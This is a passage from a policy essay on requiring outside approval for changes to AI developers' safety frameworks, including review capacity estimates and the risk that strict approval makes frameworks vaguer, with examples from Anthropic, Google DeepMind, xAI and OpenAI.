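| Cautious screening with a three-day first review | 3.9 | 6.9 | 246 |
| Cautious screening, two teams | 3.9 | 12.9 | 194 |

The first review looks like the better choice because it needs no new experts, who are scarce, but it works only if the team almost never clears an important edit by mistake. If the team wrongly clears 5 percent of important edits, the share caught falls from 97.5 to about 93 percent, and most of the benefit of cautious screening is lost. The first reviewer should clear an edit only when the answer is obvious and send on any that are doubtful.

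These are averages, and edits do not arrive evenly. For example, Anthropic put five changes into version 3.4. If three of them had needed a full review by the same team, the last would have waited three months. Agreed plans for replacing tests would shorten the queue by removing a whole class of routine edits. A regulator overseeing a dozen developers that revise this often would need roughly a dozen teams, or a much shorter review.

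### Would strict approval make frameworks vaguer?

The main objection to the scheme is that developers would put less in their frameworks. A company that needs permission to change a number can avoid the requirement by leaving the number out. Few changes to its framework would then need approval because it would contain few commitments, and the public would be worse off than with a detailed document that the company could change freely.

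Anthropic's history supports this. In version 2.0 it stopped specifying tests in advance, partly because the board would have had to approve each new set. Anthropic also reported that in the policy's first year it had to count a round of tests finished three days late as a failure to meet the policy. One of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility. The current version describes fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay on the rewrite, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle.

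But frameworks also become vaguer where nobody outside the company has to approve changes. Google DeepMind removed the numbers from its AI research threshold and the details from its monitoring without needing any outsider's consent. xAI did the same with its thresholds, and the Future of Life Institute reports that xAI's framework gives no one defined authority over such decisions. Avoiding a vote therefore cannot be the only reason for vagueness. Companies may also want to avoid criticism, legal liability or an awkward test result.

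The scores show no clear link to who approves changes either. In the ranking by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic, whose board votes on every change, got 34 percent overall. OpenAI, whose chief executive can approve changes alone, got 33 percent. Magic required board approval to raise its threshold and got 11 percent. A comparison of twelve companies that differ in size, money and attitude to risk cannot show how approval affects a framework's text. None of the twelve needed an outside body's approval, which could have a stronger effect than a board's.

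So the objection is plausible and unproven. Three parts of the scheme should make the problem smaller.

A revision that makes the text vaguer needs approval, because the screening questions cover blurred thresholds and weaker verbs. A developer therefore can't avoid approval by deleting its numbers, since the deletion would need approval too. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy would have gone to an assessor because it dropped two of its figures for testing.

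Agreed change plans would give a company much less reason to take figures out of its framework, because it could replace them by notice. The three-day delay suggests that a framework could also allow a short overrun on a deadline if the company reports it, so that a trivial lapse would not become an argument for doubling the interval.

If a commitment moves from the policy to another document, such as Anthropic's Roadmap of safety goals, weakening it should also require the same approvals as before. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making the Roadmap's goals less ambitious simply because it cannot reach them, which is a sensible aim but does not prevent it from doing so.

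Sorting revisions into tiers does not help when a framework is vague from the start. A new developer could publish only general intentions and never trigger a finding. Nuclear operators cannot do this, because the regulator examines their safety report before it grants a licence. AI developers would need to meet a minimum standard for the first version of their framework. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework combining the best provision any developer has already published on each criterion would score 51 percent, against a median of 18. A regulator could begin with provisions that several companies already use, such as naming who decides on a release, since companies could hardly call those impractical.

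There is still a case for leaving some matters open. Nobody yet knows how to set an accurate safety margin for models that do not exist, and a precise but arbitrary figure can lead staff to work on meeting it instead of looking for dangers. Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording may suit a document meant to help a company learn, though it is much less suitable for one meant to hold the company to account. A developer could mark provisions meant for learning as provisional and change them by notice, as long as no threshold or safeguard depended on them. An assessor should check those labels so that developers don't mark everything provisional.
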